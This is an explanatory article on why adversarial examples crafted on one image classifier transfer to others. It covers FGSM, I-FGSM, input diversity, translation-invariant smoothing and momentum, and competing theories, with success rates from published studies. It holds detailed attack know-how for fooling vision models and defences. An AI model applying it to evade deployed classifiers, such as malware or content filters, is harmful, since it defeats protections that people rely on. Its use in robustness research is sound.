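# How iteration schemes and input dropout make adversarial examples transfer between models

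## Transfer attacks and the terms needed to follow them

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a machine learning model misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph. For example, a person still recognises a washing machine in the changed photograph, but an image classifier gives it another label. The change added to the clean image is called the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation routine to search for the smallest perturbation that would move an image into a class they chose, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they studied.

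More surprisingly, some of their adversarial examples also fooled other networks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for a separate network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of the examples made for the smaller one. These rates are low, but random noise of a greater average size produced an error rate of 0% in both networks.

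Transferability is the degree to which adversarial examples made on one model also fool others. An attacker who cannot compute the gradients of the model under attack, called the target model, can build or download another model that does the same job. The attacker uses the gradients of this second model, called the surrogate model, to make adversarial examples and then submits them to the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, a report on a contest that Google Brain ran at the NIPS 2017 conference, put the share of examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

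### What the attacker can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who has data distributed like the target's training data. By that definition, most transfer experiments are somewhat gray-box, since the surrogate and target have usually been trained on the same image collection.

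"Black-box" also covers two situations that are very different in practice. In one, the attacker can send images to the target and use its answers to adjust the next attempt. Score-based attacks use the confidence values that the target returns, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In the other situation, the attacker gets no answers before submitting the final image and has to rely on a transfer attack. Kurakin and colleagues call the two cases black box with and without probing. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who survey 164 black-box attacks in *SoK*, call them attacks with and without interactive access. Their example of an attacker without access is someone who writes malware to evade a victim's classifier but cannot query it. They rate this setting as the hardest because the attacker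 learns nothing from failed attempts.

Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's answers, and Suya and colleagues classify attacks that use both a surrogate and queries as "hybrid". Here, "transfer attack" means the strict kind, in which the target receives only the finished image.

They are also untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, and this makes it much harder to transfer. In the 2017 contest, the best untargeted entry fooled the competing defences about 78% of the time, and the best targeted entry about 40%. The team that won both tracks found that its targeted attacks did not transfer, so it instead attacked several commonly used models directly.

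### The objective and the budget

Write x for the clean image, y for its true label and x′ for the altered image. The attacker tries to solve

maximise J(x′, y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

J is the cross-entropy loss, which training minimizes. For a single image, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. A high loss therefore means that the model gives the true class a low probability, but it does not guarantee that the model mislabels the image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call every generated image "adversarial" whether or not it fools the model, and most of the literature does the same.

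An attack must stay within a budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. The budget does not limit how many values change, and attacks usually alter nearly all of them. The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 or less because people see changes that small as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The 2017 contest drew its budgets at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. Reproducing a test requires knowing the scale, because a budget of 16 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and twice that when the code rescales images to run from −1 to 1.

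### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is a single update:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The gradient ∇J is a list with one number for every pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases, so a negative number means that lowering the value slightly would raise the loss. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, produces the whole list. The sign function then replaces each number with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero), and every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full budget, according to its sign.

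Keeping only the signs of the gradient and discarding the sizes produces the largest change in output when the model is linear. If such a model has a weight w for each input, a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. When no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the output changes most if every entry has size ε and the sign of the matching weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the output moves by εmn. This change grows with n while the change to any one pixel stays the same, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for this reasoning to carry over. It does so only approximately, since the gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide to the loss 16 units away.

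The iterative version, I-FGSM, deals with that by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the "basic iterative method":

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, the most each pixel value may move in one update, and T is the number of steps. After every step, Clip limits each value to within ε of its clean value, and keeps it between 0 and 255 so that the result is still an image. The original version used α = 1 and, for ε = 16, 20 steps. Later work mostly used T = 10 and α = ε/T = 1.6.

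Take three pixel values from an image under attack with those later settings, and suppose that three updates have already taken place. The fourth goes like this:

| | Clean value | Before the update | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 100 | 104.8 | +0.002 | 106.4 | 106.4 |
| Second pixel | 180 | 175.2 | −0.300 | 173.6 | 173.6 |
| Third pixel | 254 | 255 | +0.010 | 256.6 | 255 |

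The second gradient is 150 times the size of the first, yet both pixels move by 1.6. The third pixel reaches the maximum value on the scale. Clipping to the budget has no effect in this example, and it never has one when α = ε/T, because ten steps in the same direction add up to exactly 16, the full budget. With a step size of 16, the first pixel would land on 120.8, and clipping would return it to 116.

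Against the surrogate itself I-FGSM is far stronger than FGSM, though the repeated steps tend to overfit the perturbation to that one model.

### Dropout, in training and in attacks

Overfitting originally refers to a network adapting to peculiarities of its training data and doing worse on new data. Dropout is a common remedy. At each training step, it sets the outputs of a random share of the network's units to zero, so that the network cannot come to depend on any particular unit or small group of units. After training, all units are active again. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout did not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples.

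*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies dropout to the image during an attack, rather than to a network's units during training. This input dropout sets a random share of the image's values to zero before the attack computes each gradient. The paper combines it with an iteration framework that abandons the rule α = ε/T, so an attack can take larger steps, or more of them, than the rule allows.

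### How to read a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target model misclassifies:

success rate = (number of images for which f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of images),

where f(x′) is the label that the target returns. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, use this definition. In their tests, I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had a success rate of 99.6% on ResNet-50 itself and 36.5% on another classifier, VGG-16. The first number is a white-box rate and only the second measures transfer. Tables in this field often print the two side by side.

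The formula counts every wrong answer, including those on images the target already misclassified before they were altered. If a target has a clean error of 5%, an attack that changes nothing will score 5%. Kurakin and colleagues used a stricter measure when they tested how well adversarial images survive being printed and photographed, counting only images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. A success rate is hard to interpret, especially when it is low, unless it uses that filter or is reported with the target's clean error.

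### The two test settings

Most of the numbers that matter here come from two experimental designs, both of which use the same 1,000 images. The organisers of the 2017 contest wanted pictures that no entrant could have tuned a method to, so they gathered images that had never appeared in a public dataset. They labelled these with a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, the large labelled photo collection on which most of the classifiers discussed here train, and checked the labels by hand. Strictly, then, these are not ImageNet images, although Xie and colleagues describe them that way. The procedure probably favours images that ImageNet classifiers handle well, but it does not ensure that any particular target classifies them all correctly.

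*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework that uses human raters to evaluate attacks with no pixel budget, rejects the set partly because some images carry watermarks or other modifications, and partly out of concern that attackers get some successes "for free" on images the target already misclassifies. The second objection is the clean-error problem again. With 1,000 images, each image counts for 0.1 percentage points, so a few dozen free successes can obscure the difference between two closely matched attacks.

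Xie and colleagues use images of 299 by 299 pixels, set ε = 16 and test on ten models, all of them convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image. Four had ordinary training: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. These serve as targets and also as surrogates, singly or all together. Three more are Inception-type networks that had adversarial training, which means they were trained on adversarial examples, here from several other models, to make them resist such examples. The last three are more robust networks from work on removing noise inside the network. The earlier attacks run for 10 steps and the paper's own attacks for 50, both with a step size of 1.6, so the extra steps may account for part of any margin between them throughout the paper.

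The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shrinks images to 224 by 224 pixels and generates adversarial examples on ResNet-50 by default. For untargeted attacks, it uses ε = 16/255, α = 1.6/255 and T = 10. Its eight standard models are four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), a newer design that cuts the image into patches and computes relations between them. It also includes five defences: an adversarially trained model, a denoiser that won the defence track of the 2017 contest, a method that classifies noisy copies of the image and takes the most common answer, and two methods that try to clean the image before classification. Attacks that transform the input use a version of I-FGSM with momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new one.

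Inception-v3 is the only standard model that appears in both designs, so a success rate from one is weak evidence of how the same attack would perform in the other. The benchmark also leaves out combinations of attacks from different categories. The strongest attacks of Xie and colleagues are such combinations, so the benchmark can test only their component attacks.

Its averages also need careful reading because they include the surrogate, ResNet-50, where the attack doesn't have to transfer. For I-FGSM, the printed average over all thirteen models and defences is 27.7%. Without the 99.6% on ResNet-50, it is 21.7%.

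## Why an example made on one model often fails on another

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM loses most of its success when its examples move from ResNet-50, the surrogate, to VGG-16. Some drop is unsurprising, since the attack never used VGG-16's gradients. It is harder to explain why FGSM, which is far weaker than I-FGSM on ResNet-50, is stronger on VGG-16. FGSM fools ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but VGG-16 54.6% of the time.

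| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 48.2% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |

FGSM has the higher rate on all twelve models and defences other than the surrogate, but it leads by only 0.3 points on the adversarially trained model. Rates differ more between architectures than between attacks. Among the undefended models, both attacks do worst on the transformer ViT. Part of a rate as low as 7.5% may come from images the model misclassifies even without an attack.

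In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) used only ImageNet images that all eight of their target models classified correctly, so that errors on unaltered images would not count as successful attacks. Their I-FGSM examples, made on a ResNet-50, fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 45.3% of the time, VGG-19 16.6% of the time and Inception-v3 5.3% of the time. More than half of the examples failed even on the second ResNet-50, so differences in architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

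Nor does one step always transfer better than many. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two attacks on 30 pairs of ImageNet models, with ε = 15 and, for I-FGSM, five steps of 5. Some of their pairs:

| Surrogate | Target | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-13 | 61.9% | 91.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | 38.5% | 73.6% |
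| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 47.6% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-101 | VGG-16 | 33.1% | 40.0% |
| VGG-13 | DenseNet-121 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | 35.5% | 26.8% |

I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in 22 of the 30 pairs. FGSM did better in the other eight, all with a VGG model as the surrogate and a ResNet or DenseNet as the target. Wu and colleagues concluded that the better attack depends on how similar the two models are. Similarity probably does matter, but it can't fully explain the results, because I-FGSM also did better in the opposite direction, from ResNets and DenseNets to VGG models. In the newer benchmark, however, FGSM transfers better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. The two tests selected their images differently and used different step sizes, which also affect transfer.

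### How much the target's loss rises

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the target's loss as if it were a straight line near the clean image. Write δ for the perturbation and g for the target's gradient at the clean image x. Then

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + δ·g,

where J is the target's loss and δ·g means multiplying the change to each pixel by the target's gradient there, then adding up the products. The attacker does not know g and has to choose δ from the surrogate's gradient, ĝ. FGSM sets δ = ε·sign(ĝ), so the target's loss rises by about ε·sign(ĝ)·g.

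Take an image of four pixels, with ε = 1:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's gradient | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | |
| Perturbation | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Rise in the surrogate's loss | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Target's gradient | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | |
| Rise in the target's loss | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An attacker who knew the target's gradient could have raised the target's loss by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. The transferred perturbation falls short by 0.2 because the two gradients have opposite signs at the second pixel. A wrong sign reduces the increase in loss by twice the size of the target's gradient at that pixel, because the attack lowers the loss by that size instead of raising it. The sizes in the surrogate's gradient make no difference here. If the signs agreed on a random half of a large image's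 pixels, the increases and decreases in loss would nearly cancel, roughly as they do with random noise.

The size of the target's gradient therefore limits what any attack can gain, and the agreement between the two gradients determines how much of that gain a transferred example keeps. If the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squares of its entries) instead of the change to each pixel, the share kept equals the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example it is 0.72, close to the share of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 that the sign attack kept.

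Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, using linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. Surrogate-target pairs with a higher cosine produced more similar perturbations, and the target's error under a transferred attack was closer to its error under a direct one. The relation also held for Android malware classifiers. But these are small two-class problems, where a linear approximation is much more accurate than it is for a deep ImageNet network with a budget of 16.

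If the surrogate's loss were linear, as in the straight-line account, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and I-FGSM's ten steps of 1.6 would end at the same point as FGSM's single step of 16. The two attacks differ only because the surrogate's gradient changes between the clean image and the edge of the perturbation budget.

### Overfitting and noisy gradients

The usual explanation for this failure is overfitting. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces that explanation to earlier work on attacks. Each new gradient in I-FGSM adjusts the perturbation to the local shape of the surrogate's loss. If the target's loss has the same shape there, the adjustment helps against the target too. Otherwise it may flip the perturbation's sign at pixels where it was already right for the target. This fits both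 the 91.1% success rate between two VGG models and the poor results from VGG to DenseNet. But overfitting describes the failure more than it explains it, unless there is an independent way to tell which parts of a perturbation are specific to the surrogate.

Gubri and colleagues tested whether perturbations rely on the surrogate's exact weights by adding random noise to the weights and attacking many of the resulting copies instead of the original. Perturbations that do rely on them should lose their advantage. Success on the second ResNet-50 rose from 45.3% to 60.6%, whereas adding random noise to the gradients did not help. Their LGV method gets better copies by training the surrogate for a few more epochs at a high learning rate, and uses one copy for each step of the attack. It reached 95.4% on the second ResNet-50. So a large part of the failure between models of the same design comes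 from reliance on one set of weights. On Inception-v3, though, success rose only from 5.3% to 25.3%.

Wu and colleagues proposed that even a well-trained network's loss fluctuates with small changes to the image, so its gradient at any one point is a noisy estimate of the broader slope that other models share. To smooth out these fluctuations, they averaged the gradients from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity to the target model's gradient than the ordinary gradient did, and the similarity kept rising as they averaged over more copies.

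They also split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into the averaged direction and a remainder perpendicular to it. On the image they plotted, a small move in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small move in the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large move along the remainder did not. One image is thin evidence, but it illustrates how a direction "peculiar to the surrogate" could fool that model without fooling another.

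An attack using these averages succeeded much more often. When both attacks computed 100 gradients per image, the success rate rose from 50.1% to 80.6% for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% for transfer from VGG-13 to ResNet-152. The averaged attack also took larger steps, of size 5 instead of 1, so averaging may not account for all of the gain. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, both attacks took five steps of size 4. Averaging raised the success rate from ResNet-20 to a DenseNet from 85.9% to 97.6%, but required twenty times as many gradients.

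Averaging hardly helped when LeNet was the surrogate, raising the success rate of its examples on ResNet-20 from 30.8% to 31.7%. LeNet is an old, small network that classified only 76.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had learned the task poorly and drew its class boundaries in different places from the accurate models. Averaging removes noise from the gradient, which does not help if the smoothed gradient also points in the wrong direction.

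Complexity seems to make a surrogate worse in a similar way. Demontis and colleagues trained two versions of each classifier, one with strong regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, and one with weak regularisation. The simpler versions were better surrogates on average, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the usual training data. A complex model's loss at a given image also varied more when the researchers retrained it on another sample of the same data. If the peak of a model's loss moves whenever the training sample changes, it is a poor guide to where another model's loss peaks. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, where FGSM examples from a network with no hidden layers succeeded 62.9% to 64.4% of the time on deeper networks, while examples from a network with eight hidden layers succeeded only about 30% of the time on shallower ones. They found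 exceptions among the ResNets on CIFAR-10.

### What separately trained models share

Noise and overfitting explain why adversarial examples often fail to transfer, but not why any transfer at all. There is no obvious reason for the gradients of two networks with different architectures and different random starting weights to have the same sign.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models share by counting directions that cause misclassification. For any gradient, up to 1/c² mutually perpendicular directions of equal length can each keep a fraction c of the gradient's effect, provided the image has at least that many dimensions. If a fifth of the effect is enough to cause a misclassification, there can be 25 such directions. They built these directions from the surrogate's gradient and tested each one on both models.

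On MNIST, with two fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, the kind that most image classifiers use, where the averages fell to 15.18 and 2.24. Random mixtures still fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time.

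The group also measured how far an image has to move before its label changes. Along an adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary lay at an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. An attack that moves the image a distance of 5 carries it past both boundaries. This may be why examples that a surrogate misclassifies with high confidence tend to transfer better than examples that barely cross its boundary.

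The shared directions appear to come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each test digit along the difference between the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7. This shift, which uses no model, cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) generalized the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it predicts the label at least weakly. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that is not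 robust is fragile. Ordinary training rewards prediction alone, so a model will use fragile features as readily as robust ones. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10 images, chose a random class for each, and perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a photograph that still plainly showed a truck might be labelled "bird". A new classifier trained only on these images still reached good accuracy on the original test images with their correct labels. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the classes of unaltered images, and a second model could learn them. This is indirect evidence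 about transfer, because it shows that another model can learn the same patterns, not that it usually does. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features, so this explanation does not cover every adversarial example.

Tramèr and colleagues' last experiment tested transfer between models that rely on different features. They started with a linear classifier and a quadratic one, both over 98% accurate at telling 3s from 7s. Adversarial examples made on either model fooled the other more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two centre pixels so that the pair had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7, a pattern that a quadratic model can use but a linear one can't. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations made for one no longer worked on the other. Transfer between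 two accurate, vulnerable models is therefore not inevitable and depends on what they have learned in common.

Much of this evidence comes from tiny images. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, cites work in which different ImageNet models did not have similar weights, and suggests that such similarity may exist only on datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is a reason not to expect an overlap of 25 directions on ImageNet, but it does not refute the idea of shared features, because models can compute similar functions with very different weights.

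### Flat maxima

More recently, researchers have studied where on the surrogate's loss surface the finished example lies. An adversarial example is at a flat maximum when its loss is high and stays high after any small change to the pixels. Gubri and colleagues explain why this might help transfer by picturing the target's loss surface as a copy of the surrogate's that has shifted sideways. After a small shift, the loss is low for an example that was at a narrow peak but still high for one on a broad plateau.

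The correlation between flatness and transfer is well supported. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compares nine attacks on two surrogates and reports a very strong rank correlation. However, all nine stabilise the gradient, so they probably differ from plain I-FGSM in more than the flatness of their endpoints. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) instead adjusts the surrogate so that its outputs agree better with another model's. On the adjusted surrogate, a standard iterative attack that does not look for flat regions produced examples that had a flatter loss around them and transferred better. The adjustment changed both the surrogate's flatness and its agreement with other models, so we can't tell which one improved transfer.

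Theory came later. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) lists the lack of a theoretical link between flatness and transfer among its limitations. Zheng and colleagues supplied one in 2025. They treat the surrogates as a sample of models, much as training images are a sample of images, and ask how well an attack on the sample carries over to unseen models. Standard theory assumes that the seen and unseen cases come from the same distribution, which is false when the surrogate is a ResNet and the target a transformer. Their bound therefore has three parts:

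expected failure on targets ≤ failure on the surrogates + penalty for sharpness + penalty for the difference between surrogates and targets.

The DRAP paper flips the sign of the loss, so its "flat minima" are the flat maxima described here. An attacker who makes all three terms small has a guarantee, but an upper bound does not show that flatness is necessary, and an attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot measure the third term. The DRAP attack looks for flat regions across a deliberately varied set of surrogates, and the paper reports that both the flatness and the variety contributed to its success.

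Flatness alone is probably not enough. Gubri and colleagues note that the flattest possible surface would have no gradient anywhere, so gradient attacks would fail on it. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) similarly points out that searching for a flat region can lower the loss an attack reaches, and an example in a flat region with low loss may not fool any model.

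*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also credits flatter peaks with better transfer, but some of its results raise a different difficulty for that explanation. RAP, an attack that computes its gradient at the weakest point near the current image, fooled a MobileNet 89.1% of the time and the transformer ViT-B/16 23.7% of the time. PGN, which penalises large gradients, scored 85.9% and 50.7%. Flatness on the surrogate is the same for every target, so it cannot alone explain why RAP did slightly better on the MobileNet while PGN fooled ViT-B/16 about twice as often.

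### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer better

Adversarial training is normally a defence, but it can also improve a surrogate. Springer and colleagues reported in 2021 that examples made on models trained against very small perturbations transferred better than those made on ordinary models. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small set of ImageNet classes. As the surrogates were trained against larger perturbations, attacks on ordinary targets first succeeded more often, then less often.

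The explanation uses two measurements, smoothness and gradient similarity. Smoothness describes how fast the gradient changes as the image changes. It is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, averaged over the data. A smaller value means a smoother model. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, which appeared in the first-order account. As the training perturbations grew, the surrogates became smoother, but their gradients became less similar to the target's. When the perturbations are small, the added smoothness helps transfer more than the lost similarity hurts it, but the reverse is true when they are large.

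Zhang and colleagues suspect that similarity falls because adversarial training images are not quite natural images, so the surrogate learns from a different distribution than the target did. To test this, they changed the training data in four other ways: blending pairs of images, pasting patches from one image into another, blanking out patches, and softening the labels so that the correct class no longer had a probability of 1. All four changes reduced gradient similarity and made transfer worse. The softened labels are the most informative case because they made the surrogates smoother on both datasets, yet the examples still transferred less well.

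Training can also make a surrogate smoother without changing the data. Penalising large gradients with respect to the image gave the smoothest models, but examples made on them did not always transfer better than examples made on models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low training loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation kept the surrogate's gradients more similar to the target's. Examples made on surrogates trained with both methods transferred best. Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound on the chance of transfer that includes both smoothness and gradient similarity, but it depends on the lowest gradient similarity over all images, so it may be far below actual success rates.

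Another possible explanation involves features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, a perturbation aimed at a robust feature should also disturb the related fragile features in other models, and a slightly robust surrogate would help find such perturbations. This accounts for the initial rise in success, but the shift in training data more directly explains why success should fall again after stronger adversarial training.

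### Where the explanations disagree

Several of these accounts are compatible. Shared features could explain why two gradients agree, and ripples in the surrogate's loss could explain why they agree imperfectly. The accounts differ on what should happen when the surrogate and the target change places. I-FGSM succeeded 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, but 15.9% of the time in the other direction. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence against any account based only on similar boundaries, because similarity is the same in both directions. The same objection applies to shared features and to the cosine between gradients.

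The first-order account can produce some asymmetry, because the size of the target's gradient matters and may differ between the two models. With the sign attack, even the share of the possible gain can change. In the four-pixel example, swapping the two models gives a rise of 0.8 out of a possible 1.2, or 67%, compared with 71% before. This difference is much smaller than the one between 58.7% and 15.9%. Noisy gradients and overfitting explain asymmetry more naturally, since both depend on the surrogate's loss surface and much less on the target's. If the VGG gradients are noisier, examples made on VGG models should transfer poorly, and averaging should help them a lot. In the comparison with 100 gradients per image, averaging did double the success rate of VGG-13 examples on DenseNet-121, from 24.1% to 49.2%.

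Zhang and colleagues' experiments distinguish the effect of a surrogate's smoothness from that of its similarity to the target. Adversarial training and softened labels both make a surrogate smoother, but success rose and then fell as adversarial training got stronger, and softened labels did not help. A smoother surrogate is therefore not always better, which limits Demontis and colleagues' advice to choose strongly regularised surrogates. They compared only two levels of regularisation for each kind of classifier, so they could not have seen success rise and then fall.

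The evidence does not distinguish the flat-maxima explanation from the noisy-gradient explanation. An attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image in effect maximises the average loss in a small neighbourhood, which is also a way to look for a flat maximum, so its success supports both explanations equally. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to make the loss flatter around the point where the adversarial example ends up, without changing the surrogate's agreement with the target. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they measured the curvature of whole models on their data, not the curvature around individual adversarial examples.

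## Momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing

All of these explanations treat a perturbation as partly right for other models and partly fitted to the surrogate alone. DI-TI-MI, the attack to which Xie and colleagues add input dropout, tries to shrink the fitted part by changing I-FGSM in three places. DI alters the image before it enters the surrogate, TI smooths the gradient that comes out, and MI combines that gradient with the earlier ones. One update runs in this order:

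1. Resize and pad the image, with probability p: R(xₜ; p).
2. Compute the gradient and smooth it: h = W ∗ ∇J(R(xₜ; p), y).
3. Normalise the result and add it to a running sum: gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + h/‖h‖₁, starting from g₀ = 0.
4. Take the step: xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁) ).

W is a small grid of weights called a kernel, and ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each value in the gradient with a weighted average of the values around it. ‖h‖₁ is the L1 norm of h, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum is kept at each step. Xie and colleagues use p = 0.7, a 15×15 kernel and μ = 1.0. With p = 0, a 1×1 kernel and μ = 0, the attack is plain I-FGSM. The full attack takes about as much computation as I-FGSM, since each step still needs only one gradient.

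### Random resizing and padding

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, by Cihang Xie (not the Pengfei Xie of the dropout paper), Zhang and colleagues (2018), introduced DI, short for "diverse inputs". In their version, R enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels and places it at random on a 330×330 background of zeros. The picture grows by at most 10% and moves by at most 31 pixels. R leaves the image unchanged with probability 1 − p, so at p = 0.7 about seven of ten gradients come from an altered image. The attack draws a new size and position at every step, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the resizing to the original pixels.

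Random resizing comes from data augmentation, where training on resized, cropped or rotated photographs keeps a network from overfitting. In an attack, it should keep the perturbation from depending on exactly how the pixels line up with the surrogate's filters, because that alignment changes from step to step. Attacks that rotated or flipped the image instead transferred less well than those that resized and padded it.

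"Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity" tested random resizing (DI) on 5,000 ImageNet images that all seven of its networks classified correctly, with ε = 15, a step size of 1 and p = 0.5. When adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 were tested on Inception-v4, I-FGSM succeeded 14.8% of the time. Adding DI raised this to 35.5%, adding momentum raised it to 36.6%, and adding both raised it to 63.9%. The joint gain of 49.1 points is larger than the sum of the separate gains (42.5), so resizing and momentum probably correct different faults. Even together, they succeeded only 14.3% of the time against an adversarially trained Inception-v3.

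A higher p increased transfer but lowered success on the surrogates. Xie, Zhang and colleagues recommend p = 1 for a target unlike any known network, so p = 0.7 is a compromise that may be unnecessary when only transfer matters.

The headline result for DI with momentum is an average success rate of 73.0% against defences from the 2017 contest, compared with 66.4% for momentum alone, the method that had won the contest. But three of the six models in that average were also among the eight surrogates, so their rates do not measure transfer. On the other three, which were the top contest defences, adding DI raised the average from 35.7% to 51.4%, more than twice the gain across all six. The largest increase, from 45.7% to 69.8%, was against the runner-up, which itself uses random resizing and padding. Against the winning defence, a denoiser, success rose only from 14.9% to 20.0%.

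### Smoothing the gradient

TI stands for "translation-invariant", and Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, designed it for defended targets. They had plotted which regions of an image different networks rely on. The maps for ordinary networks looked alike, while those for the defences looked different, and a perturbation aimed at the surrogate's regions might therefore miss the defence's regions. Their remedy was to make one perturbation work for many shifted copies of the image:

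maximise Σ wᵢⱼ · J(Sᵢⱼ(x′), y).

Sᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, each between −k and k, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that copy. A 15×15 kernel corresponds to k = 7, which means 225 copies and, if each copy's gradient is computed separately, 225 gradients per step.

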